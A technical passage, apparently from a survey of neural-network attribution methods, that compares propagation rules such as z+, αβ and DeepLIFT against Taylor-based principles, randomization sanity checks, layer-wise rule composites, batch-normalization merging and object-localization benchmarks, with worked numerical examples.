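4. In a term that contains only N, there is no P to remove. The input still gets α·z_i/P of the term, although only the negative inputs produced it.

Inputs with negative contributions receive parts of the purely positive terms in the same way. Rescale avoids the problem because it divides by P + N, and every term in its expansion contains a power of P + N.

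The fault shows up in a neuron that adds contributions of 3 and −1. The inputs don't interact, so the second and third principles allow only the scores (3, −1). The z+ rule, which is the αβ rule with α = 1 and β = 0, gives (2, 0) because it subtracts the second input's effect from the first input's score. The αβ rule with α = 2 and β = 1 gives (4, −2). The γ rule isn't among the fourteen methods, but it fails too, giving about (2.73, −0.73) with γ = 0.25.

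Deep Taylor decomposition can't be modified to meet this principle, because its scores must never be negative and the principle requires a score of −1 here. The choice between non-negative scores and the principle depends on whether the scores should show evidence against the output.

### The limits of the verdicts

For the αβ rule, deep Taylor decomposition, DeepLIFT and Deep SHAP, the theorems treat one neuron as the output and the layer below it as the inputs. They don't cover a whole network, and a rule can meet the principles at every layer and still break them for the network as a whole. In the earlier example y = ReLU(max(x1, x2) − 1) at (2, 1), the whole output is an independent effect of x1, but Deep SHAP gives x2 a score of 0.25, which breaks the second principle.

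The numerical check doesn't test the propagation rules either. Deng and colleagues compared their formulas with actual scores for seven methods on models trained on handwritten digits, and the average error was at most 2.7%. They left out the layer-by-layer methods because the formulas for those methods describe single layers. They also used only the first two orders of the expansion and a reference close to the input, where such an expansion is most accurate, whereas a black image is usually much further away.

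The verdict on the ε rule depends on the network. For gradient × input, which the rule equals in a ReLU network when ε is negligible, Deng and colleagues expand around the input x and use the expansion to estimate the output at zero. The approximation error is then

f(x) − f(0) − Σ_i x_i ∂f/∂x_i

In a ReLU network without biases, f(0) is zero and the sum equals f(x), so the error is zero and the first principle holds. Sarpong and Commey also overlook this case when they list gradient × input as complete only for linear models. But biases can make the error large, as they did in Gibaru and Nyiri's test on VGG-16.

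When gradient × input fails, the choice of expansion determines which principle it breaks. If x1²x2x3² is expanded around a zero reference, as for most of the other methods, gradient × input breaks the third principle instead. Multiplying each input by its derivative gives scores of 2, 1 and 2 times the interaction. No term is missing, but the scores add up to five times the effect. Integrated gradients gives the same scores divided by five.

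Deng, Zou and colleagues (2020) rated the methods differently in an earlier version of the framework, *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods*. Their three principles were low approximation error, correct assignment of terms, and an unbiased reference, from which all features differ by similar amounts. They found that only expected gradients met all three. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule and the ε rule met only the first, and gradient × input met none, even though they describe it as equivalent to the ε rule.

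Deng and colleagues rated Rescale more favorably in 2023 than in 2020, although its formula stayed the same. In 2020, they wrote its score as the input's first-order term plus a proportional share of all inputs' higher-order terms, which looks like misallocation. In 2023, they relied on the rule's equivalence within a single layer to integrated gradients, which divides each term only among the inputs that take part in it. Both descriptions are correct, so a rule should fail only if no way of writing its scores meets the principles. The αβ rule fails this test at the neuron with contributions of 3 and −1, where only one pair of scores is allowed.

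Both versions report that methods meeting more principles tend to do better in experiments. One measure, infidelity, is the average squared error when the scores are used to predict how the output responds to changes in the input. The other is how many of the highest-scored pixels lie inside a hand-drawn box around the object. In the 2023 version, methods that met all three principles usually had lower infidelity on handwritten digits and located objects slightly better in ImageNet photographs. But the two versions use different sets of principles and reach different verdicts on DeepLIFT, and both sets correlated with the same measures, so the correlation is weak evidence for either set. Deng and colleagues also say that meeting the principles doesn't make an attribution ideal.

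### What the principles leave undecided

In the two-input example at (2, 1), the whole output of 1 is an interaction effect, because either input alone gives 0. The second principle allows this effect to be split between both inputs, and the third requires the shares to add up to 1. Gradient × input and Rescale give (0, 1), the z+ rule gives (1, 0) and RevealCancel gives (0.5, 0.5). All of these allocations qualify, as would (5, −4).

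Only symmetry requires (0.5, 0.5), and only in its stronger, game-theoretic version. That version is defined on the outputs for each subset of inputs, where x1 and x2 are interchangeable because each contributes nothing alone. The weaker version doesn't apply because the inputs have different values, so integrated gradients can satisfy it and still give (0, 1).

The principles don't guarantee implementation invariance either. For the networks f and g at (3, 1), x1 has an independent effect of 2, x2 has none, and their interaction is −1. Rescale splits the interaction equally between x1 and x2 for f, but assigns all of it to x2 for g. The principles allow both divisions, even though f and g compute the same function.

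Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method depends on choices, and they list five: how to represent an absent feature, the reference, the path from the reference to the input, the way of altering inputs, and the conservation rule. For f = x1x2 at (1, 1), integrated gradients gives (0.5, 0.5) with a reference of (0, 0) but (0, 1) with a reference of (1, 0). In Deng and colleagues' terms, the second reference turns the interaction into an independent effect of x2, so only (0, 1) satisfies the principles. Changing the reference can thus settle a division that the principles left open, but the attribution then explains the change in output from a different starting point.

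The taxonomy includes a ten-item checklist for reporting such choices. For propagation rules, a paper needs to give the rule used at each layer and its treatment of biases as well as the reference, because the same network, input and zero reference can produce scores of either (0, 1) or (1, 0). Changing only the treatment of biases changed the basic rule's scores for f from (3, −1) to (1.5, −0.5).

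## Randomizing a network's last layers and seeing which explanations change

Besides checking a rule against axioms and principles, we can test it on a trained network by replacing some of the learned weights with random ones and recalculating the attribution. The random weights ruin the network's predictions. If the attribution stays the same, it doesn't depend on the learned weights that produced the original prediction, so it can't explain that prediction.

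### The original test

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced this randomization test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* and ran it in two ways. In the cascading version, they randomized the output layer first and then worked down toward the input until no learned weights remained. In the independent version, they randomized a single layer and kept the others as trained. They applied the test to smaller networks that classified handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, and to Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier that they randomized in 17 stages.

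The gradient maps changed, but the guided backpropagation maps stayed the same no matter which layers were random. Sixt and colleagues confirmed that the second result was partly due to a bug in the code, which kept the maps identical even when the early layers were random. In their own runs, the maps still stayed the same after they randomized the last layer, so the main finding holds.

For gradient × input and integrated gradients, how much the maps appeared to change depended on how similarity was measured. The outline of a bird was still visible in the maps after several stages of randomization. The ranking of pixels by absolute score also stayed similar, but the correlation between rankings by signed score fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The outline comes from multiplying by the input. Multiplying an image of a handwritten digit by random numbers still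 gives a picture of the digit, because the background stays at zero.

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a simple edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network. Its pictures looked much like those of guided backpropagation. The researchers showed how this resemblance can arise in a network with one 3 × 3 filter, a ReLU and a sum over all positions. The derivative at a pixel depends only on which of the nine ReLUs around it are active. In a uniform region, every pixel has the same pattern of active ReLUs and so the same derivative, while at an edge the pattern changes.

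A companion test randomized the data instead, by training a network on shuffled labels until it had memorized more than 95% of them and comparing its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. The gradient's maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a digit, although the network trained on shuffled labels had learned nothing general about digits.

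### Why later layers drop out of the z+ rule

Sixt and colleagues found that most of the other changed backward passes fail the randomization test too. For the z+ rule, they proved why.

The rule passes relevance back through a layer by multiplying it by a matrix Z. Column j of Z lists the share of neuron j's relevance that goes to each neuron in the layer below. The entries are nonnegative, and each column sums to 1. Multiplying the relevance at the top by one such matrix per layer, Z_1 Z_2 … Z_n, gives the input scores.

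This example has three layers with two neurons each. The columns of Z_1 are (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6), those of Z_2 are (0.8, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.7), and those of Z_3 are (0.6, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.8). The table shows where one unit of relevance ends up if it starts at either of the top two neurons.

| Layers in the product | Scores from the first neuron | Scores from the second neuron | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
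| Z_1 | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.40, 0.60) | 0.30 |
| Z_1 Z_2 | (0.64, 0.36) | (0.49, 0.51) | 0.15 |
| Z_1 Z_2 Z_3 | (0.58, 0.42) | (0.52, 0.48) | 0.06 |

Each new column is a weighted average of the two columns in the row above, so it lies between them. If the top two neurons were the logits for "cat" and "dog", their maps would already be hard to tell apart after three layers.

The general theorem covers a sequence of non-negative matrices of limited size that approaches a limit. If the limit has no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles, the product converges to a matrix of rank one. Such a matrix has the form cγᵀ, where c and γ are fixed vectors, and multiplying it by any vector v gives

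cγᵀv = (γᵀv) c

Here γᵀv is a single number, so the result points in the direction c whatever v is. The proof tracks the widest angle between any two columns of the product. Averaging can't widen this angle, and it shrinks to zero unless one of the excluded cases applies.

For the z+ rule, each column sums to 1, so γᵀv is the total relevance, which equals the logit. Once the product has converged, the later layers can therefore change only the map's overall size and sign. Randomizing the last layer sometimes flipped the sign, since it can make a positive logit negative. Sixt and colleagues allowed for this by comparing each map with both the original and its negative and keeping the higher similarity.

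The two-input example, f = ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x1 − x2) at x = (2, 1), reaches rank one in a single layer. In both hidden neurons, x1 makes the only positive contribution, so both columns of Z are (1, 0). Suppose randomization replaces the output weights (1, −1) with (−1, 3), which also happen to give an output of 1:

| Rule | Output weights (1, −1) | Output weights (−1, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | (0, 1) | (4, −3) |
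| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel | (0.5, 0.5) | (2.5, −1.5) |
| z+ rule | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

With the new weights, raising x2 lowers the output instead of raising it. The z+ scores don't register the difference.

How fast the columns converge in a real network depends on its layers. Two neurons that share no inputs have columns at right angles, a case the theorem excludes. This happens in 1 × 1 convolutions, where each output position depends on only one input position, so the columns align separately at each position. Larger kernels overlap and spread the convergence across the image, though more slowly than fully connected layers do. In a simulation with random non-negative matrices the size of VGG-16's layers, all columns pointed in the same direction after seven multiplications, to within rounding error.

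Negative shares can prevent this convergence. If a layer's columns are (3, −2) and (−2, 3), applying it twice gives (13, −12) and (−12, 13), which point in almost opposite directions. The basic rule allows this. However, a few negative entries aren't always enough, since matrices with small negative parts still converged in the simulations.

### The experiments

Sixt and colleagues tested a small CIFAR-10 network with four convolutional and two fully connected layers, and two ImageNet classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. They used 200 validation images and ran three tests:

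- **Random logit.** They left the network alone and compared the map for the correct class with the map for a randomly chosen class.
- **Randomized weights.** They repeated the cascading test from the last layer down.
- **Random relevance.** They replaced the relevance at a late layer with random numbers, continued the backward pass, and measured how closely the results of different random starts aligned. With five random vectors per image, this gave 1,000 paths.

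The first two tests measured similarity with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch and equals 1 if they are identical. The third used the cosine of the angle between two relevance vectors, which equals 1 if the vectors point the same way.

The methods fell into two groups. The first group, which included the z+ rule, deep Taylor decomposition, PatternAttribution, guided backpropagation and the deconvolutional network, gave almost the same map for a random class as for the correct one, with an SSIM very close to 1. For one photograph, the z+ maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were practically identical. The SSIM for the remaining methods was between 0.4 and 0.8. The methods split the same way when the researchers randomized the weights, and the first group's maps stayed similar even after some of the convolutional layers were random.

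In the third test, random relevance vectors aligned to a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 for every method except the basic rule and DeepLIFT. The z+ rule was among the fastest to converge. Even in the six-layer CIFAR-10 network, its median cosine similarity was within a millionth of 1. The αβ rule also converged at its usual setting of α = 2 and β = 1. At α = 5 and β = 4, it converged less on VGG-16 but produced noisier maps.

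PatternAttribution needs a separate explanation because its matrices can have negative entries. The formula for its patterns includes a covariance matrix, which shifts them all towards the direction in which a layer's inputs vary most, so the patterns of different neurons resemble one another. But the backward pass also multiplies the patterns by the weights, and Sixt and colleagues could not prove that the resulting product must converge. Instead, they measured it for one set of patterns for VGG-16, where it converged more slowly than with the z+ rule.

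### Why DeepLIFT is different

DeepLIFT also separates positive from negative relevance, but it avoids convergence because its rule for weighted sums lets the two kinds mix. Positive relevance at a lower layer comes from both positive relevance passing through positive weights and negative relevance passing through negative weights from the layer above. In the two-input example, this is how x2 gets credit for weakening a neuron that lowers the output.

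To check this explanation, Sixt and colleagues removed the mixing. In the changed version, positive relevance passed only through positive weights and negative relevance only through negative weights. That leaves two separate chains of matrices. One contains only non-negative entries. The other contains only non-positive ones, and apart from alternating signs it behaves the same way. As predicted, this version converged, and it was one of the fastest to do so. (On ResNet-50, numerical errors spoiled the measurement for the first layers.)

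The ablation is strong evidence that the mixing of signs keeps DeepLIFT sensitive to later layers. It isn't evidence that DeepLIFT's scores are otherwise correct, since gradient × input also depends on the later layers even though its maps are noisy.

Sixt and colleagues also gave two reasons why so few people had noticed the problem. When the correct explanation is unknown, people can easily blame the network for an odd one. The standard image datasets also usually show one object per picture, so a map that ignores the class still highlights the right object. Ignoring the class may be harmless for some uses. They mention brain scans in Alzheimer's disease, where local features are enough to predict the disease and the images contain no competing evidence.

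### Proposed repairs

Other researchers had already noticed that the z+ rule is insensitive to the class being explained and had suggested three kinds of fix. Sixt and colleagues thought that none of them removed the cause of the insensitivity.

Contrastive relevance propagation calculates one z+ map for the chosen class and another for all the other classes together. It scales each map to sum to 1, subtracts the second from the first and keeps the positive part. In the three-layer example, subtracting (0.52, 0.48) from (0.58, 0.42) gives (0.06, −0.06), so the map for the first class is (0.06, 0) and the map for the second is (0, 0.06). The classes now have completely different maps, but these maps consist only of the small difference left after convergence. Another three layers like these would reduce the 0.06 to 0.0036. This reduction is hard to see in a heatmap because the colours are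 usually rescaled to the largest score. A small difference can still carry real information until rounding errors become too large relative to it, so this objection is a reason for caution but doesn't prove that the maps are wrong.

Contrastive excitation backpropagation changes the rule only at the last fully connected layer. It calculates the z+ shares twice, once with the layer's weights and once with their signs reversed, and subtracts the second set from the first. The starting relevance then contains negative values, and the maps differ more between classes. But the layers below still use the z+ rule, so Sixt and colleagues argue that the maps would become insensitive to the class again in a network with more fully connected layers.

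Mixed rules, also called composites, apply the basic rule to the fully connected layers and the αβ rule to the convolutional ones. When Sixt and colleagues randomized VGG-16's weights, the maps changed mainly in the brightness of whole regions, while the fine detail within each region stayed the same. The random-relevance test explains this, because the vectors stayed distinct through the fully connected layers and began to align where the αβ rule took over. The class can therefore affect which part of the image gets relevance, but it has little effect on which details stand out there.

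On ResNet-50, mixing the rules helped less. This network has a single fully connected layer, and the averaging layer just below it sends the same gradient to every position. The last convolutional layers work on a grid of only 7 × 7 positions, so a few 3 × 3 kernels can connect the whole grid, and the columns align across the image. Sixt and colleagues suggested passing negative relevance back through all the layers instead, as DeepLIFT does.

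### The reply from the developers of relevance propagation

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, objected to using the randomization test to rank methods. Several of them had helped develop layer-wise relevance propagation. They first pointed out that guided backpropagation and relevance propagation did badly in the randomization test but well in tests that hid parts of the image.

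Their occlusion test used the first 1,000 images of the ImageNet validation set and the classifiers ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0. They divided each image into regions, took the 30 with the highest average attribution scores, and replaced them one after another with the same regions from a blurred copy of the image. Blurring removes texture but keeps the colours, so a blurred region looks less artificial than a grey or random one. They ran the test with regions 8 and 15 pixels wide and recorded how far the softmax score fell.

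On all three networks, guided backpropagation and several relevance rules clearly outperformed the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients. The randomization test gave nearly the reverse ranking. Binder and colleagues gave two reasons for the conflict.

**Noise looks like sensitivity.** For two patches with variances σ_A² and σ_B² and covariance σ_AB, one factor of the SSIM is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

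where C is a small constant. Suppose both variances are 1 and C is 0.01. Identical patches then score 1, patches with a correlation of 0.5 score about 0.5, and uncorrelated patches score about 0.005. Binder and colleagues proved that among maps whose covariance isn't negative, the expected SSIM is lowest when the covariance is zero. A method that drew a new random map every time would therefore get nearly the best possible result, although it would ignore the network completely. Rank correlation and squared error have the same fault. After scaling the maps to a mean square of 1, two unrelated maps with an average of zero differ by a mean squared error of 2, and the gradient and integrated gradients scored close to 2.

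Randomizing the top layers leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a part of the image, the layers above can't respond to it either, whether their weights are trained or random, so a faithful map should give that part a low score in both cases. Binder and colleagues kept the first 12 layers of a VGG-16 and randomized the rest five times. In the relevance maps for a photograph of a fish, a golf ball and a church, many contours kept their relevance, and smooth areas such as grass and water stayed irrelevant.

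Strong activations also tend to stay influential under random weights. Take two equally large groups of neurons, where every activation in the first group is at least ten times as large as every activation in the second. Give all of them random weights with a mean of zero. When the first group's total contribution is positive, the second group's exceeds it with a probability of at most

½ − arctan(10)/π ≈ 0.03

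For groups of different sizes, the 10 becomes 10 × √(size of first group / size of second group). The theorem covers a single neuron, so for whole networks Binder and colleagues rely on examples and on activations measured in trained classifiers.

Another reason residual networks resist randomization is that each block adds its input to its output. When Binder and colleagues randomized one convolutional layer in a late block of a ResNet-34, the 1,000 logits remained strongly correlated with their original values. The relevance that passed through the randomized weights changed, but most of the relevance bypassed them, so the map as a whole hardly changed. This is what a faithful explanation should do when the prediction barely changes.

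Binder, Weber and colleagues didn't dispute that an explanation should depend on the weights. They concluded that the test can show whether randomization changes a map, but shouldn't be used to rank methods by how much their maps change. In the conference version of the paper (2023), they put more emphasis on combining several tests, and suggested that randomizing from the bottom up might avoid part of the problem with strong activations.

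### Weighing the two sides

The reply is convincing about ranking, since noise lowers the similarity between maps and gradients are noisy. But it doesn't answer the strongest evidence from Sixt and colleagues, because their random-logit test randomizes no weights and instead explains a different output of the same trained network. The maps should be somewhat similar, since all classes share the lower layers, but the maps for a cat and a dog should not be practically identical. Noise can explain why gradient methods score as low as 0.4 in this test, but not why other methods score almost 1.

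The occlusion results are compatible with this. When a photograph shows one main object, hiding that object lowers the score for its class, so a map that always highlights the main object does well even if it is the same for every class. In Gibaru and Nyiri's results for VGG-16, the z+ rule did well in their occlusion test but barely distinguished the network's top two classes. As in that test, gradient × input is also at a disadvantage because its scores cancel within a region.

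Methods can also rank differently in different tests based on removing pixels. Sixt and colleagues point to a 2018 experiment by Sara Hooker and colleagues, who removed the highest-scored pixels and then retrained the network so that it could adapt to damaged images. Guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did equally badly, both worse than choosing pixels at random.

The z+ rule and guided backpropagation can therefore help show where an image contains features the network detects, but they are poor at explaining why it chose one class over another. That requires a method whose map changes with the class, and users should also check that the change isn't just noise.

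### Revised tests

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld argue that the choice of task confounds the results of the original experiments. If the only object in an image is also the only thing worth highlighting, a trained and a random network may give similar maps for reasons unrelated to the attribution method. Their version of the test combines several objects or parts of objects in one image, so the position of the relevant features is known. Guided backpropagation passes this version, according to *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023).

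In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) proposed two revisions of the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT). Smooth MPRT reduces the effect of noise by adding random noise to the image 50 times and averaging the 50 resulting maps before comparing the trained network with the randomized one. The researchers also randomized the layers in order, starting with those nearest the input.

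As Binder and colleagues would predict, averaging made the gradient methods look less sensitive, while the z+ rule and guided backpropagation scored about the same as before. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods fell only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Using up to 300 noisy copies changed the results little. The noise that averaging removes therefore seems to account for only about a tenth of the gap.

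Efficient MPRT avoids comparing maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the scores of a map into bins and calculates the entropy

ξ = −Σ_i p_i log p_i

where p_i is the fraction of scores in bin i. Entropy is low if most scores fall into a few bins and high if they are spread evenly. The result of the test is the relative increase in entropy after randomizing the whole network:

(ξ_random − ξ_trained) / ξ_trained

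For instance, an increase from 2.0 to 2.5 gives 0.25. The idea is that a random network's output is less informative, so its explanation should look more disordered. The test needs only two maps per image, whereas the original needs a new one after each layer is randomized.

Hedström and colleagues applied Efficient MPRT to ten attribution methods on VGG-16, ResNet-18 and a small network for images of digits and clothing. No method was consistently best, and guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the original finding. A purely random map usually ranked near the bottom, as it should, but in some settings the ε rule, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad ranked slightly lower. The researchers also measured the reliability of the tests on a scale where 1 is perfect. Efficient MPRT scored between 0.55 and 0.74, a modest improvement over the original test's 0.52 to 0.69.

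They note that every method's maps changed to some degree, and conclude that all the methods pass the basic test of depending on the weights. This doesn't contradict Sixt and colleagues, whose complaint was about the later layers. Randomizing the whole network also randomizes the early layers, which z+ maps do depend on, so a z+ map can pass Efficient MPRT and still be the same for every class. The entropy also ignores where the scores are, so moving all the relevance from a cat to a dog would leave it unchanged if the scores stayed the same.

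Researchers now use several versions of the randomization test. *REPEAT* (2024), which estimates the uncertainty of explanations, uses Efficient MPRT because the original takes so much computation. The review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) lists versions that randomize the whole network, randomize one layer at a time, or work through the layers from either end. It also describes an opposite test, which changes the network without changing its behaviour, so any change in the explanation is a fault.

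*Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) reports three versions of this test for a method that explains a network by masking parts of the input. Most of the correlations between the original and new maps were low, between −0.18 and 0.30, but the correlation was 0.92 when only the fourth of the listed layers was randomized. The method uses only the network's outputs, so randomizing that layer probably hardly changed them. If so, this is an example of Binder and colleagues' point that a map can stay the same because the network still behaves the same way. Measuring the change in output along with the change in the map would help to distinguish this case from one where the explanation method misses a real change in the network's behavior.

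A study of satellite image classifiers, *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), pairs Efficient MPRT with the random-logit test. This is sensible because the random-logit test covers what Efficient MPRT misses. The test still measures similarity with SSIM, so a noisy method can get a good result because noise can lower the similarity between the maps for two classes. High similarity is a clear warning, but repeating the comparison on slightly altered copies of the image would help to show whether low similarity comes from noise.

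## Mixing rules across the layers of an image classifier

The basic rule produces maps that depend on the class being explained but are noisy in deep networks, while the z+ rule produces stable maps that barely change with the class. Practitioners therefore usually combine them in a composite, which assigns different propagation rules to different layers. Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues note in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (2019) that composites had become common practice because their maps looked better, before anyone had measured whether the maps were better.

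### VGG-16 from output to pixels

VGG-16 takes a 224 × 224 colour image. Its 13 convolutional layers form five groups, and a max pooling layer after each group halves the grid's height and width, leaving 7 × 7 positions with 512 channels after the fifth. Three dense layers turn these 25,088 numbers into 1,000 logits. A standard composite explains one logit as follows.

1. Give the chosen logit a relevance equal to its value, and give the other 999 logits zero.
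2. Apply the basic rule, or the ε rule with a small ε, to the three dense layers. These layers weigh the evidence for and against each class, so negative contributions matter here. The z+ rule would discard them, and its maps lose the class fastest in fully connected layers. With only three layers, the basic rule's noise has little room to build up. Kohlbrenner and colleagues add that the αβ rule assumes positive activations, whereas a logit can be negative.
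3. Arrange the resulting scores on the 7 × 7 grid. Each max pooling layer usually sends its relevance to the winning position, and each ReLU passes relevance on unchanged.
4. Apply the z+, αβ or γ rule to the convolutional layers. There are enough of these layers for the basic rule's large positive and negative shares to pile up, and favouring positive contributions prevents this.
5. Use a separate rule at the first layer, because pixel values can be negative after rescaling and a pixel value of zero doesn't mean that nothing is there. One option is the z^B rule, which needs the lowest and highest possible pixel values. The other is the flat rule, which divides a neuron's relevance equally among its inputs:

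R_i = Σ_j R_j / n_j

Here n_j is the number of inputs to neuron j, which is 27 for a 3 × 3 kernel and three colour channels. The flat rule ignores both weights and pixel values, so adding a constant to every pixel doesn't change how it divides relevance.

The flat rule also controls how fine the map is. When Kohlbrenner and colleagues used it only at the first layer, the map showed small local features. As they used it in more of the convolutional layers, the map became coarser, until it showed only roughly where the object was.

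The software package Zennit replaces the gradient of each layer with a chosen rule, as described in its guide *Using Rules, Composites, and Canonizers*. One of its ready-made composites uses the ε rule for dense layers and the z+ rule for convolutions. Composites have also been used on data other than photographs. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) compares attribution methods for geoscience, including two composites, one with the flat rule and one without.

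### Skip connections in ResNet

Residual networks need two further steps. The first handles skip connections, which add a block's input x to its output F(x). An addition is a weighted sum with both weights equal to 1, so the basic rule divides the relevance in proportion to the two terms. If x = 3, F(x) = 1 and the relevance is 4, the skip connection gets 3 and the block gets 1.

A program that doesn't treat the addition as a layer uses the ordinary gradient there. The derivative of a sum with respect to each term is 1, so both branches receive the full relevance of 4 and the total doubles. ResNet-50 has 16 such blocks. If every other step conserved relevance, the total at the pixels would be 2^16, or about 65,000, times the logit. Zennit avoids this by replacing each addition with an explicit sum layer that can have its own rule.

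### Merging batch normalization

The second step concerns batch normalization, which keeps the values in each channel on a similar scale during training. After training, it applies a fixed formula to each convolution's output z:

BN(z) = s(z − μ) + b

where μ is the channel's average in training, s is a scale that combines a learned weight with the channel's spread, and b is a learned shift. Because the formula is linear, the preceding convolution can absorb it. If the convolution has weights W and bias c, the merged layer has

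W_new = sW,  c_new = s(c − μ) + b

The network computes the same function as before with one layer fewer. Rewriting a network in this way is called canonization.

Skipping the merge can reverse the signs of the scores. Suppose two inputs contribute 1 and −2 to a convolution's output, which is therefore −1. Let μ = −3, s = 1 and b = 0, so that batch normalization turns −1 into 2. The ReLU leaves this value unchanged. Suppose its relevance is also 2. In the merged layer, the contributions are still 1 and −2, with a bias of 3. The basic rule gives the inputs 1 and −2, and the bias absorbs 3. If the program instead passes the relevance through batch normalization unchanged, it divides by the convolution's output of −1 and gives the inputs −2 and 4, even though the first input raised the neuron's value and the second lowered it.

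The basic rule can also give the correct relevance without merging, by treating batch normalization as a separate layer and including its bias. The z+ rule fails here because the convolution's output of −1 is a negative contribution to the normalized value, so the bias receives all the relevance and the inputs receive none. In the merged layer, the first input would receive 0.5. A negative scale s causes another error if relevance passes through batch normalization unchanged, because the z+ rule then assigns relevance to the inputs that lowered the normalized value.

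Batch normalization is easy to merge in VGG and ResNet, where it directly follows a convolution. DenseNet is harder because each block receives the outputs of many earlier blocks and normalizes them before a ReLU and a convolution. To make merging possible, Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022) swap the order of batch normalization and the ReLU in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*. Batch normalization maps z to s(z − μ) + b, which for positive s is positive only if z exceeds μ − b/s. They therefore replace the ReLU with a function that raises values below this threshold to the threshold and leaves higher values unchanged. Batch normalization then comes directly before the next convolution and can merge with it.

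They tested merging on up to 640 images from each of 50 ImageNet classes, and on a network that answers questions about pictures. Merging generally improved the explanations for every architecture, but the size of the effect depended on which aspect of quality they measured.

Merging batch normalization into an adjacent layer makes the scores independent of whether the network is written with the two as separate layers. The rules are still not implementation invariant, because the two-input network and its mirror image get different z+ scores even though neither contains batch normalization.

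### Do composites locate objects better?

Kohlbrenner and colleagues measured how much of the positive relevance fell inside hand-drawn boxes around the objects. Their main score corrects for the size of the box:

μ_w = (R_in / R_tot) × (S_tot / S_in)

R_in and R_tot are the positive relevance in the box and in the whole image, and S_in and S_tot are the corresponding areas. If a box covers a quarter of the image and contains half of the relevance, the score is 2. A map that spreads relevance evenly scores 1.

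They used VGG-16 with the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, each labelled with one class, and CaffeNet, a shallower network, with about 10,000 images from Pascal VOC, a dataset whose photographs often show several kinds of object. For Pascal VOC, they explained every class present in each image, which gave about 15,000 maps.

| Rules | Pascal VOC, CaffeNet | ImageNet, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Composite, α = 2, flat first layer | 2.72 | 1.90 |
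| Composite, α = 2 | 2.48 | 1.80 |
| Composite, α = 1 | 2.66 | 1.70 |
| Basic rule throughout | 2.13 | 1.35 |
| αβ rule throughout, α = 2 | 1.84 | 1.70 |
| z+ rule throughout (α = 1) | 1.49 | 1.61 |
| Guided backpropagation | 1.94 | 1.64 |

On Pascal VOC, every composite clearly outperformed every rule used alone. One would expect composites to help most on this dataset, because a map that ignores the target class also highlights the other objects in the photograph.

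The ImageNet results are less consistent than Kohlbrenner and colleagues' conclusion suggests. The composite with α = 1 only matched the αβ rule with α = 2, and without the correction for box size it did slightly worse, with 69.0% of its positive relevance inside the boxes against 70.6%. The best composite had 71.4% and guided backpropagation 71.0%. Ignoring the class lowers this score only slightly when each image has one labelled object.

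The best value of α also varies. GoogleNet and VGG-16 are both deeper than CaffeNet, but Montavon and colleagues preferred α = 1 for GoogleNet, while α = 2 did better here on VGG-16.

The box test assumes that the networks base their predictions on the objects. Kohlbrenner and colleagues checked this by covering either the object or the rest of the image with average pixel values. Covering the object lowered the logit more, so the assumption holds on average, but it can fail for a particular image. If a network recognises a boat by the water around it, a faithful map will highlight the water and score lower than a map from a method that simply finds objects.

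### Removing regions from the image

Tests that remove parts of the image don't assume that the network looks at the object. Wojciech Samek, Alexander Binder and co-authors introduced the region-perturbation test in 2015. They replaced regions of 9 × 9 pixels with random values, starting with the highest-scored region, and recorded how far the class score fell. After L replacements, the result for one image is

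(1 / (L + 1)) × Σ_k [ f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) ]

where x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k replacements and the sum runs from k = 0 to L. If the score falls from 10 to 7 and then to 5, the result is (0 + 3 + 5)/3, or about 2.7. A map that ranks the important regions first gets a higher result.

Layer-wise relevance propagation outperformed both the gradient and the deconvolutional network on three collections of photographs, with 100 replacements per image. This result supports relevance propagation but not composites in particular, because the test used single rules throughout the network. The test also depends only on the ranking of the regions. Doubling every score or adding a constant would leave the result unchanged, so the test can't check whether the scores are the right size. As with Binder and colleagues' later occlusion results, a map can also do well by highlighting the main object regardless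 of the class being explained.

### Questions with known answers

A third kind of test uses artificial images for which the relevant region is known. Arras, Osman and Samek tested the z+ rule on one such benchmark, CLEVR-XAI, which contains 10,000 pictures of simple shapes and about 40,000 simple questions about them, such as what colour a particular object is. The network chooses among 28 possible answers. Since each simple question concerns a known object, the dataset includes an outline of the pixels that should receive relevance.

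It comes with two measures. Relevance mass accuracy is the fraction of all relevance that lies inside the outline. Relevance rank accuracy is the fraction of the K highest-scored pixels that lie inside the outline, where K is the number of pixels in the outline. If the outline covers 200 pixels and 150 of the 200 highest-scored pixels are inside it, the rank accuracy is 75%.

The z+ rule's good results on this benchmark are surprising, because a rule that ignores the later layers shouldn't be able to tell which object a question is about. When Sixt and Landgraf repeated the experiment, their network reached 93.5% accuracy, close to the 93.3% in the original study. They then made 1,000 comparisons between the map for the correct answer and two others. One was for a wrong answer of the same type, such as "cube" instead of "sphere", and the other was for the correct answer to a different question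 about the same picture.

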